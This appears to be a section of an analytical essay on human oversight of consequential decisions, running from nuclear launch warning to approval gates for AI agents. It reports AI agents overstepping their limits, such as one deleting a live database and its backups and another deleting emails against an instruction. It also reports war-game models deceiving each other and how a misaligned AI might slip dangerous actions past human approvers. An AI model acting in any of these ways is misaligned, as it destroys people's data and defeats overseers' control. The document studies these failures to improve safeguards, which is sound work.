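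Waiting has a very high quasi-option value in missile warning, because a leader will know within half an hour whether warheads have landed. A launch deadline removes that value by forcing the decision before then.

The United States created such a deadline when it planned for "launch under attack", firing its land-based missiles before incoming warheads can destroy them. Bruce Blair, a nuclear-command expert whose views the Archive reports, thought this option weakened earlier safeguards, such as confirming that an attack was under way.

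Suppose that launching at a false alarm would cause a loss of M, and that if the attack is real, launching before it lands is better than launching afterwards by V. The leader should launch early only if the chance of a real attack exceeds

M / (M + V).

If V equals M, the threshold is 50%, and the 96% confidence from two agreeing sensors would be enough to justify a launch. If V is only a hundredth of M, the threshold is 99%, and the leader should wait even if both sensors agree. Submarines at sea make V small because they can retaliate even after everything on land is destroyed. Forces that can survive a first strike therefore help human judgment more than an extra officer in the bunker would, because they give the officer time to judge the warning correctly.

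Some responses to an alarm keep options open. Strategic Air Command could recall bombers after takeoff, but not missiles after launch. Hart and Goldwater defended starting the bombers' engines for this reason. But the other side may see the bombers moving and start its own preparations. When journalists asked an American official in 1980 whether this could cause a chain reaction, he would say only that he hoped the Soviet Union had equally good safeguards.

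### The case for automatic retaliation

Soviet leaders in the 1980s feared an attack that would kill everyone who could order their submarines to fire, so they built a system called Perimeter. According to the Archive, if a few officers in a bunker lost contact with the leadership and nuclear bombs were exploding, they could launch rockets that would transmit firing orders to the missiles. The system was semi-automatic because the officers still had to act.

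Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, two American nuclear strategists, argued in 2019 that the United States should consider an automated retaliation system of its own because new weapons were leaving presidents too little time to respond. An enemy who knows that retaliation is certain has nothing to gain by killing the country's leaders. I think the best argument for such a system is that it could make leaders more patient, because a president who knows that retaliation will follow any attack doesn't have to launch on an uncertain warning.

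An automated launch system might fire by mistake. If an accidental launch is as bad as an attack, and the yearly chance is 1 in 10,000 for an accident and 1 in 1,000 for an attack, the system has to prevent more than a tenth of attacks to be worthwhile. Nobody can measure either probability. By the rule of three, it would take about 30,000 years of operation without an accident to show that the accident rate was no higher than 1 in 10,000.

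An automated retaliation system deters only enemies who know about it, and the Soviet Union kept its system, Perimeter, secret. A state can also make retaliation credible without a machine. British prime ministers write letters to submarine commanders with instructions to follow if the government has been destroyed. This transfers authority to another human, who has time to check whether the country still exists. The letters can't guarantee retaliation, but for a leader who mainly fears an accidental war, that is partly an advantage.

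### What governments have promised

As of December 2026, no binding treaty requires human control of nuclear launches. In the United States, a defence law passed in December 2024 states that the use of AI should not compromise the principle that people must act to carry out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. The 2022 Nuclear Posture Review goes further, promising a human "in the loop" for actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions to start or end nuclear use, according to the Swedish peace research institute SIPRI (2026). That review came from the previous administration, and the Arms Control Association's *U.S. to Embrace Limited Nuclear War in New Guidance* (2026) reported a change in nuclear guidance in August 2026.

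France and the United Kingdom joined the United States in a similar pledge in 2022. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, the first joint statement of this kind by the two countries. Russia gives less detail, but *AI and nuclear command, control and communications* (2024) finds that all five nuclear states recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty stress human oversight. India told a UN forum in 2025 that human judgment over autonomous weapons is essential, but it hasn't endorsed the declarations of the main international summits on military AI, according to SIPRI.

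Agreement at the United Nations is harder to reach. The General Assembly passed a resolution on military AI in December 2024. The United States and Russia opposed a second resolution, passed a year later, on AI in nuclear command systems. The Daily Sitka Sentinel's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (2026) reports that on December 4, 2026, the 75 parties to the treaty banning nuclear weapons called on nuclear states to ensure human control, but that all nine had boycotted the conference.

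In *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, Kimball (2026) calls the "human in the loop" principle necessary but insufficient, because governments haven't agreed what it means or how to enforce it. A promise of human control over only the final decision would let an AI interpret the sensor data, estimate the chance of an attack and draw up the list of responses. A president with five minutes and one AI-generated assessment would be in much the same position as the Patriot crews. Kimball also wants nuclear states to give up plans for prompt retaliation, which would give the human more time to decide.

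### Language models in simulated crises

Researchers have studied how language models behave when acting as national leaders. In 2024, Rivera and colleagues tested five models in simulations where eight fictional countries interacted over 14 turns. All five tended to escalate, and a few runs ended in nuclear attacks. Lamparth and colleagues compared models with 214 national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models often chose as the experts did, but could be more aggressive and reacted strongly to changes in the scenario.

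In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne had three newer models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play nuclear-armed rivals in 21 games with over 300 turns in total. The models could announce one action and take another, and they used this to deceive each other. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. Full-scale nuclear attacks were rare, but no model surrendered or gave its opponent what it wanted.

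These results are a good reason not to let such models choose a response or draw up a leader's list of options. How far the results apply to a real crisis is unclear. Payne had no human players for comparison, the models had only the information provided in the game, and developers have since released stronger models. Behaviour may also depend on details that shouldn't matter, such as the language of the prompt. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) points out that all of Payne's games were in English, and examines whether prompts in Japanese make models more restrained.

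None of these games tested Petrov's task, which was to work out whether an attack was happening. A model that escalates too readily when playing a leader might still be good at recognising a false alarm.

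## Human approval of irreversible actions by AI agents

AI agents that use software tools can delete files, send messages and change databases, and a common safeguard is to make them ask a person first. The person can approve the proposed action or refuse it, but usually doesn't work out an alternative. Economists call this a veto. It gives the person less power than advice does, but more than delegation.

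### What a veto does to the AI's proposals

Suppose the grid AI, with its bias of 0.1, proposes a cut, and the operator can only approve it or fall back on a default of cutting half of demand. If the right cut is 0.45, the AI prefers 0.55. The operator would refuse that if she knew the state, because the default of 0.5 is closer to 0.45. The AI therefore has a reason to disguise the state whenever knowing it would lead her to choose the default.

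Lubensky and Schmidbauer (2016), in *Equilibrium Informativeness in Veto-Based Delegation*, derive the most informative equilibrium. With a default of 0.5, the AI accepts the default when the right cut is between 0.4 and 0.5. It proposes 0.7 when the right cut is between 0.5 and 0.7, and 0.9 when it is between 0.7 and 0.8. For any other right cut, the AI proposes what it wants, which is 0.1 too much, and the human approves. The veto therefore loses information near the default and does not reduce the AI's bias elsewhere.

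The table applies their equilibria to three defaults. The last column uses the fourth power of the mistake instead of the square.

| Arrangement | Expected quadratic loss | Expected loss when k is 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Advice | 0.0308 | 0.00213 |
| Delegation | 0.0100 | 0.00010 |
| Veto, default of no cut | 0.0107 | 0.00014 |
| Veto, default of half | 0.0113 | 0.00019 |
| Veto, default of 90% | 0.0087 | 0.00008 |

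The middle rows illustrate Dessein's finding that keeping a veto usually hurts the principal. The harm is small under quadratic loss. The operator still does far better than under advice because she can't replace the AI's number with her own. A steeper loss makes the harm larger because, with the veto, the AI's mistakes range from 0 to 0.2 instead of always being 0.1.

Dessein makes an exception for extreme conflicts of interest. In the uniform model, a veto can be better than delegation when the bias exceeds a third of the distance between the default and the top of the range, provided the principal isn't too averse to risk. If the default is 0.5 and the top of the range is 1, the bias must exceed about 0.17.

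The last row uses a different default. *Veto-based delegation* (Mylovanov 2008) proves that a principal who picks the right default can get her best achievable outcome from a veto. The 2005 working-paper version shows that the right default in the uniform model is 1 − b, here 0.9. The AI then proposes the cut it wants, up to 0.9. The operator approves every such proposal because rejection would lead to an even larger cut. The result is the same as under the best cap.

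Mylovanov proves that this works only if she can't also choose a more moderate cut, because she would use it to correct the AI's bias. Many approval prompts let the user refuse and then type a different instruction, which makes these prompts somewhat more like advice.

A veto can also help by discouraging bad proposals. Marino's *Delegation versus Veto in Organizational Games of Strategic Communication* (2007) finds that a veto beats delegation at any feasible level of conflict if it leads the agent to drop enough low-quality projects. Lubensky and Schmidbauer show that the disagreement between Marino and Dessein depends on which states are common, not on Marino's lower default, as some economists believe. If the right cut nearly always lies between 0.4 and 0.5, a default of 0.5 gives an average loss of about 0.003, a third of the loss from delegation. A veto is therefore most useful when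 the default is usually close to right.

These models assume that the agent's bias is constant, so its proposals always depend on the state. An AI with an unintended aim might instead want the same thing in every state. In *The optimality of (stochastic) veto delegation*, Hu and Lei study such an agent and find that a veto arrangement is optimal when the principal is more averse than the agent to the risk of leaving the status quo.

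### Why a veto is cheap when refusing is safe

If refusing a proposal leaves everything as it was, a mistaken refusal loses only the benefit of that action. Suppose an AI agent proposes deleting unused databases. Each good deletion saves $100, but one proposal in 100,000 would delete a live database and lose $1 million. A human approver catches 14% of the dangerous proposals and wrongly refuses 1% of the good ones. She prevents an average loss of $1.40 per proposal, and her mistaken refusals lose $1. If each check takes ten seconds and her time is worth $60 an hour, checking costs another 17 cents, which leaves a net saving of about 23 cents per proposal.

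If deleting the live database would lose $100 million, even a careless approver prevents an average loss of $140 per proposal at the same expense, which makes her well worth paying.

On the overloaded grid, refusing a proposal can also cause the disaster. The same approver, facing the same rate of dangerous proposals, would do more harm than good if she wrongly refused more than about 1.4 in a million of the good ones.

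*Delegation in Veto Bargaining* (Kartik, Kleiner and Van Weelden, 2021) shows that when a proposer doesn't know what the approver wants, under reasonable conditions both do better if the proposer offers a range of options instead of a single one. For example, an agent that isn't sure whether a user wants old messages deleted could also offer to archive them. Offering options helps when the approver knows what she wants, but it doesn't help her notice that a database is live.

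### How deployed agents sort their actions

An agent that asked for approval before every action would be nearly useless, so developers have to choose which actions need it. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (Huang and Zhou, 2026) describes a common pattern called an approval gate, which sorts actions by whether they can be undone and how much damage they could do. The gate blocks some actions unconditionally, allows low-risk ones automatically and sends the rest to a human. Huang and Zhou pair the gate with limits on possible damage, such as restricted network access and spending caps, because actions that are harmless individually can be dangerous together.

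Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, originally asked its users before running commands or changing files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a replacement with three tiers:

- Reading and searching files needs no check, because it changes nothing.
- Edits inside the project folder also go ahead, because programmers can review them and restore earlier versions.
- A second AI model checks everything else, including most commands, web requests and changes outside the project.

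The checking model has more than twenty default rules against irreversible destruction, sending private data elsewhere, weakening security and bypassing review on shared systems. When the model blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer method. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, a human takes over.

The checker receives the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't persuade it to approve an action. A human approver usually sees those explanations.

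Most users of Claude Code no longer approve each action. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that an automatic check became the default on several paid plans in August 2026. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

### Reversibility classes

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) proposes a more explicit scale. The paper rates 536 tools that agents can use through the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting AI models to other software.

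| Class | Meaning | Example | Tools | Suggested rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R0 | Changes nothing | Reading a database | 333 | Act |
| R1 | The agent can restore the earlier state exactly | Saving a version of a program | 31 | Act, then notify |
| R2 | A further action can make up for it at a limited, known cost | Creating a database table | 18 | Ask, or use an agreed budget |
| R3 | Recovery needs a human or an outside process, or unlimited effort | Closing a browser tab | 39 | Ask every time |
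| R4 | Nobody can reverse it or make up for it | Sending private data to outsiders | 115 | Never act alone |

The system treats any tool it doesn't recognise as R4. A tool's class can also depend on how the agent uses it and what the agent has done before. For example, once an agent has read data, a "session guard" treats any tool that could send data out as R4, unless the destination is on an approved list.

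Waghmare and Sufi applied these rules to 2,158 recorded runs of an AI agent. In some runs, attackers had planted instructions in the material the agent read. Waghmare and Sufi could trace 29 successful attacks to a particular action. The session guard would have asked for approval before all 29 actions, while a simpler rule that asks before any change but not before reading would have asked before 18. In 1,209 runs without an attack, the guard would have asked 1,904 times, only nine more than the simpler rule.

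The whole improvement comes from 11 attacks that involved fetching web pages, which can leak data through the web address. If the guard treats fetching a page as ordinary reading, it catches the same 18 attacks as before. By the rule of three, even catching all 29 is consistent with a miss rate as high as about one in ten. All the runs used a single older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

The ratings are also uncertain. Sufi reviewed a sample with AI assistance and approved 148 ratings. Only 75 matched the original list, and 67 were higher, often because he made different assumptions about who might see a change or who could reverse it. Waghmare and Sufi don't treat this review as an independent check.

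Replaying old runs can't show how people would have answered the system's questions, but the number of questions gives some reason to worry. Of the 770 harmless runs in which the agent originally succeeded, only 119 would have finished without an interruption.

### What makes an action reversible

Under Waghmare and Sufi's definition, an agent can exactly undo an action only if somebody recorded the earlier state in full, the agent has the authority to restore it, and nobody outside has seen or acted on the change. A backup meets the first condition, but it can't reverse the disclosure of a secret that outsiders have already read.

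Undoing an agent's action can also cause harm if someone has made changes since. In one experiment, an agent edited a file and a colleague then edited another paragraph. Restoring the saved copy removed the agent's mistake but also erased the colleague's work. A method that compared all three versions kept that work, but when both edits were on the same line, somebody else had to decide. In a database test, deleting a table that the agent had created also deleted a row that somebody had since added.

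Even closing a browser tab can be irreversible, depending on the browser and the type of text editor on the page. When Waghmare and Sufi reopened a closed tab, Chromium and Firefox restored unsaved text in a plain text box, but Safari left the box empty. None of the three restored unsaved text in a more elaborate editor.

An approver needs to know more than the name of the action. "Delete volume" might cause a minor inconvenience or put a company out of business, depending on where the backups are.

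### The PocketOS deletion

Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports that Jeremy Crane, the founder of PocketOS, a startup that makes software for car rental businesses, wrote on X that a Cursor programming agent running Claude Opus 4.6 had deleted the company's live database and its backups with one command. The AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page dates the incident to April 24, 2026.

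According to Crane, the agent was doing a routine task in a staging environment, a test copy of the system. It found that some login details didn't match and decided to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's cloud provider. It searched for an access key and found one in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created that key to manage web addresses and didn't know it could also delete live data.

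No person had to confirm the deletion. gu-log's *9 Seconds to Wipe Production* (2026) reports that Railway kept the backups in the same volume as the data, so the deletion erased them too, and that the most recent copy PocketOS could recover on its own was three months old. PocketOS's service was down for 30 hours.

The deletion could have been undone within 48 hours if somebody had made it through Railway's website, but a command sent directly by a program took effect at once. A Railway employee had explained this difference in the support thread *Postgress volume lost* to another customer who lost a volume on April 13.

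According to Tom's Hardware, Railway eventually recovered PocketOS's data and now applies the 48-hour window to programs as well. A support request from the customer docrocket-mad, *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, attributes the recovery to Railway's off-site disaster backups. The deletion was therefore reversible, but neither the agent nor PocketOS had good reason to count on that.

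An approval prompt might not have prevented the deletion. The command identified the volume only by a string of letters and numbers and didn't show that the volume held live data or the backups. A person who trusted the agent and saw only that command could easily have approved it. The 48-hour window protects against this mistake even if the approver misses it.

### A request for approval that the agent ignored

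On February 23, 2026, Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, asked OpenClaw, an open-source agent, to suggest which emails to archive or delete, and told it "don't action until I tell you to". SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026), which quotes her posts on X, reports that the agent began deleting messages anyway.

The same procedure had worked for weeks on a smaller test inbox. Her real inbox was much larger, and the agent seems to have lost the instruction when it condensed the contents to fit its working memory. She told it to stop, but it continued. She couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer it was on, "like I was defusing a bomb". She later called it a "rookie mistake".

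Yue's instruction gave her a veto only as long as the agent retained the instruction and followed it. If the mail program had refused to delete anything without her confirmation, her veto would not have depended on the agent, just as the cap on the grid's switches did not. The agent's success on the test inbox was also weak evidence that it would handle her real inbox safely, because the failure seems to have depended on the real inbox's size.

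### How often agents exceed their authority

Single incidents don't show how common unauthorised actions by agents are. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) turned 44 real cases into 286 test tasks. The study ran four models with three kinds of agent software, at two levels of reasoning effort. Nothing in the test environment blocked unauthorised actions, and agents could always complete the task without them.

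Agents exceeded their authority in 19.2% of 6,864 runs. The rate ranged from 10.5% for the best combination of model and software to 26.6% for the worst. More reasoning made almost no difference overall. In matched tasks, agents exceeded their authority more often under ordinary pressures, such as a vague request (23.5%), than when an attacker had planted instructions (17.6%).

The 19.2% figure is far too high to use as ε, the chance of a disastrous action. Zhang and colleagues built the tasks around situations in which agents had already misbehaved, and many of the unauthorised actions were trivial, such as reacting to a post. But tasks in which the unauthorised action would cause direct safety or privacy harm accounted for 63% of the violations, or about 12% of all runs. The figure may also omit some violations, because it counts only those the researchers had defined in advance.

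Runs in which the agent consulted the user before finishing had a lower rate, 14.0% against 21.6%. Asking may help, or the agents and tasks that lead to questions may be safer anyway. The difference remained after Zhang and colleagues adjusted for the model, software, reasoning effort and subject area. However, their simulated user refused every unauthorised action that an agent proposed, and real users are much less reliable.

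### Whether people notice the bad proposal

Claude Code users approved 93% of its permission prompts according to Anthropic's earlier article, and 97% according to its August 2026 article. These rates don't measure q, the chance that a person follows a catastrophic recommendation, because nearly all the prompts were probably safe, and a person who made no mistakes would also have approved most of them.

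Anthropic measured something much closer to q in an experiment with 1,053 paid software testers. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced one permission prompt with a request to approve a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands.

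The testers added little to the automatic check. The check missed 116 of the dangerous commands, and the testers caught only 6 of those. Requiring approval from both would have lowered the share of dangerous commands that got through from 11.0% to 10.4%.

There are good reasons to be cautious about these numbers. Anthropic sells the product, and the experiment supported a decision that makes it more convenient. The testers worked in an artificial environment and had no data of their own to lose. On the other hand, they knew they were being evaluated, which might have made them more careful than usual, and the commands were clearly dangerous. The automatic check also did worse in an earlier test, where it missed 17% of 52 dangerous actions that agents had really attempted.

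The low detection rate fits older research. In a flight-simulation experiment that Skitka, Mosier and Burdick published in 1999, participants who had a usually accurate computer aid missed events that it did not report. They also followed its wrong recommendations when other instruments, which they knew to be reliable, contradicted it. Psychologists call both kinds of error automation bias.

Wrong AI suggestions can mislead experts too. In 2023, Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms alongside suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The most experienced group gave the right rating 82% of the time when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. For the least experienced group, the figures were 80% and 20%.

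People are also more likely to miss something when it is rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner found in 2005 that people searching images for a target missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in 100 did. A catastrophic proposal would be far rarer. If one proposal in 100,000 is catastrophic and a programmer reviews 100 a day, she will see one about every 1,000 working days, after approving roughly 100,000 harmless ones.

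*When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone covering 106 experiments, found that people working with an AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. The losses were concentrated in decision tasks. Combinations tended to do better than either party when the human was stronger, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was stronger.

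This is evidence against adding a less informed human to every decision, but it is weaker evidence about catastrophes because most of the experiments measured average performance. An approver who makes a few ordinary decisions worse could still be worthwhile if she prevents one disaster, and an average wouldn't show that benefit. Anthropic's experiment is more relevant to catastrophes because it tested whether people notice a rare and dangerous proposal.

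### Plausible values of q

For routine prompts, the best available estimate of q is about 0.86, rising to about 0.95 in long sessions. The earlier break-even limit on ε rises from about 2 in 100,000 when q is 0 to about 15 in 100,000 when q is 0.86 and about 40 in 100,000 when q is 0.95. A human who approves nearly everything therefore loses the benefits of delegation and gains little safety.

For rare decisions that get proper attention, q is probably much lower. Users of Claude Code rejected 39% of the plans it presented for approval, compared with 3% of its individual permission requests, so they seem to read some proposals. Many of those rejections may have been about taste or efficiency, so the 39% figure doesn't measure how many dangerous plans users would catch. A reviewer who sees one proposal a week, has an hour to consider it and can check the facts independently might have a q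 of 0.2 or 0.5, but no experiment here establishes which.

This suggests using automatic checks and undo windows for ordinary actions and saving human attention for the few irreversible ones. On this view, Anthropic's advice to review high-stakes changes personally makes sense even though its testers did badly, but less so if those changes are mixed in with hundreds of other prompts.

q also depends on why the AI makes the bad proposal. An agent that has confused two databases may propose an obviously strange deletion. A misaligned AI that wanted approval could wait until the fiftieth prompt, split the action into harmless-looking steps or describe it misleadingly. The value of q for that AI could be close to 1, even if the same person catches most honest mistakes.

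Adding a second approver provides limited protection. If two people each approve 86% of dangerous proposals and their mistakes are independent, both will approve 74%. In practice they would tend to miss the same proposals, because they see the same misleading description. The automatic check has a similar weakness if it comes from the same developer as the agent and misses the same dangers. This is one reason to keep a human approver with separate information, even when the check is better on average.

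Organisations can measure their own q by copying Anthropic's method and planting harmless imitations of dangerous proposals. Airport security similarly inserts images of fake weapons into scans of real luggage. With planted proposals, approvers also see dangerous-looking proposals more often, which may keep them alert. But the measured q applies only to the kinds of danger that someone thought to imitate.

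### What European law requires of the overseer

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. High-risk systems include safety components used in running the electricity supply. A general programming agent isn't high-risk merely because it can delete files.

The oversight must suit the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people responsible must be able to:

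- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it behaves abnormally
- remain aware of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name
- interpret the system's output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- stop it safely, for example with a stop button.

A separate article requires the organisation using the system to give this job to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. For systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces, Article 14 requires, with some exceptions, that at least two people verify a match before anybody acts on it.

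Under the Act as passed in 2024, Article 14 was to apply from August 2, 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing this to December 2, 2027 at the latest for listed uses such as electricity supply, and to August 2, 2028 at the latest for AI in regulated products.

Article 14 doesn't require a human to approve every action, which allows for an AI that has to act within seconds. It also sets no minimum share of bad outputs that an overseer must catch. A power company could give its operators training, authority and a stop button and still have a q of 0.86, and it probably wouldn't find out without testing them.
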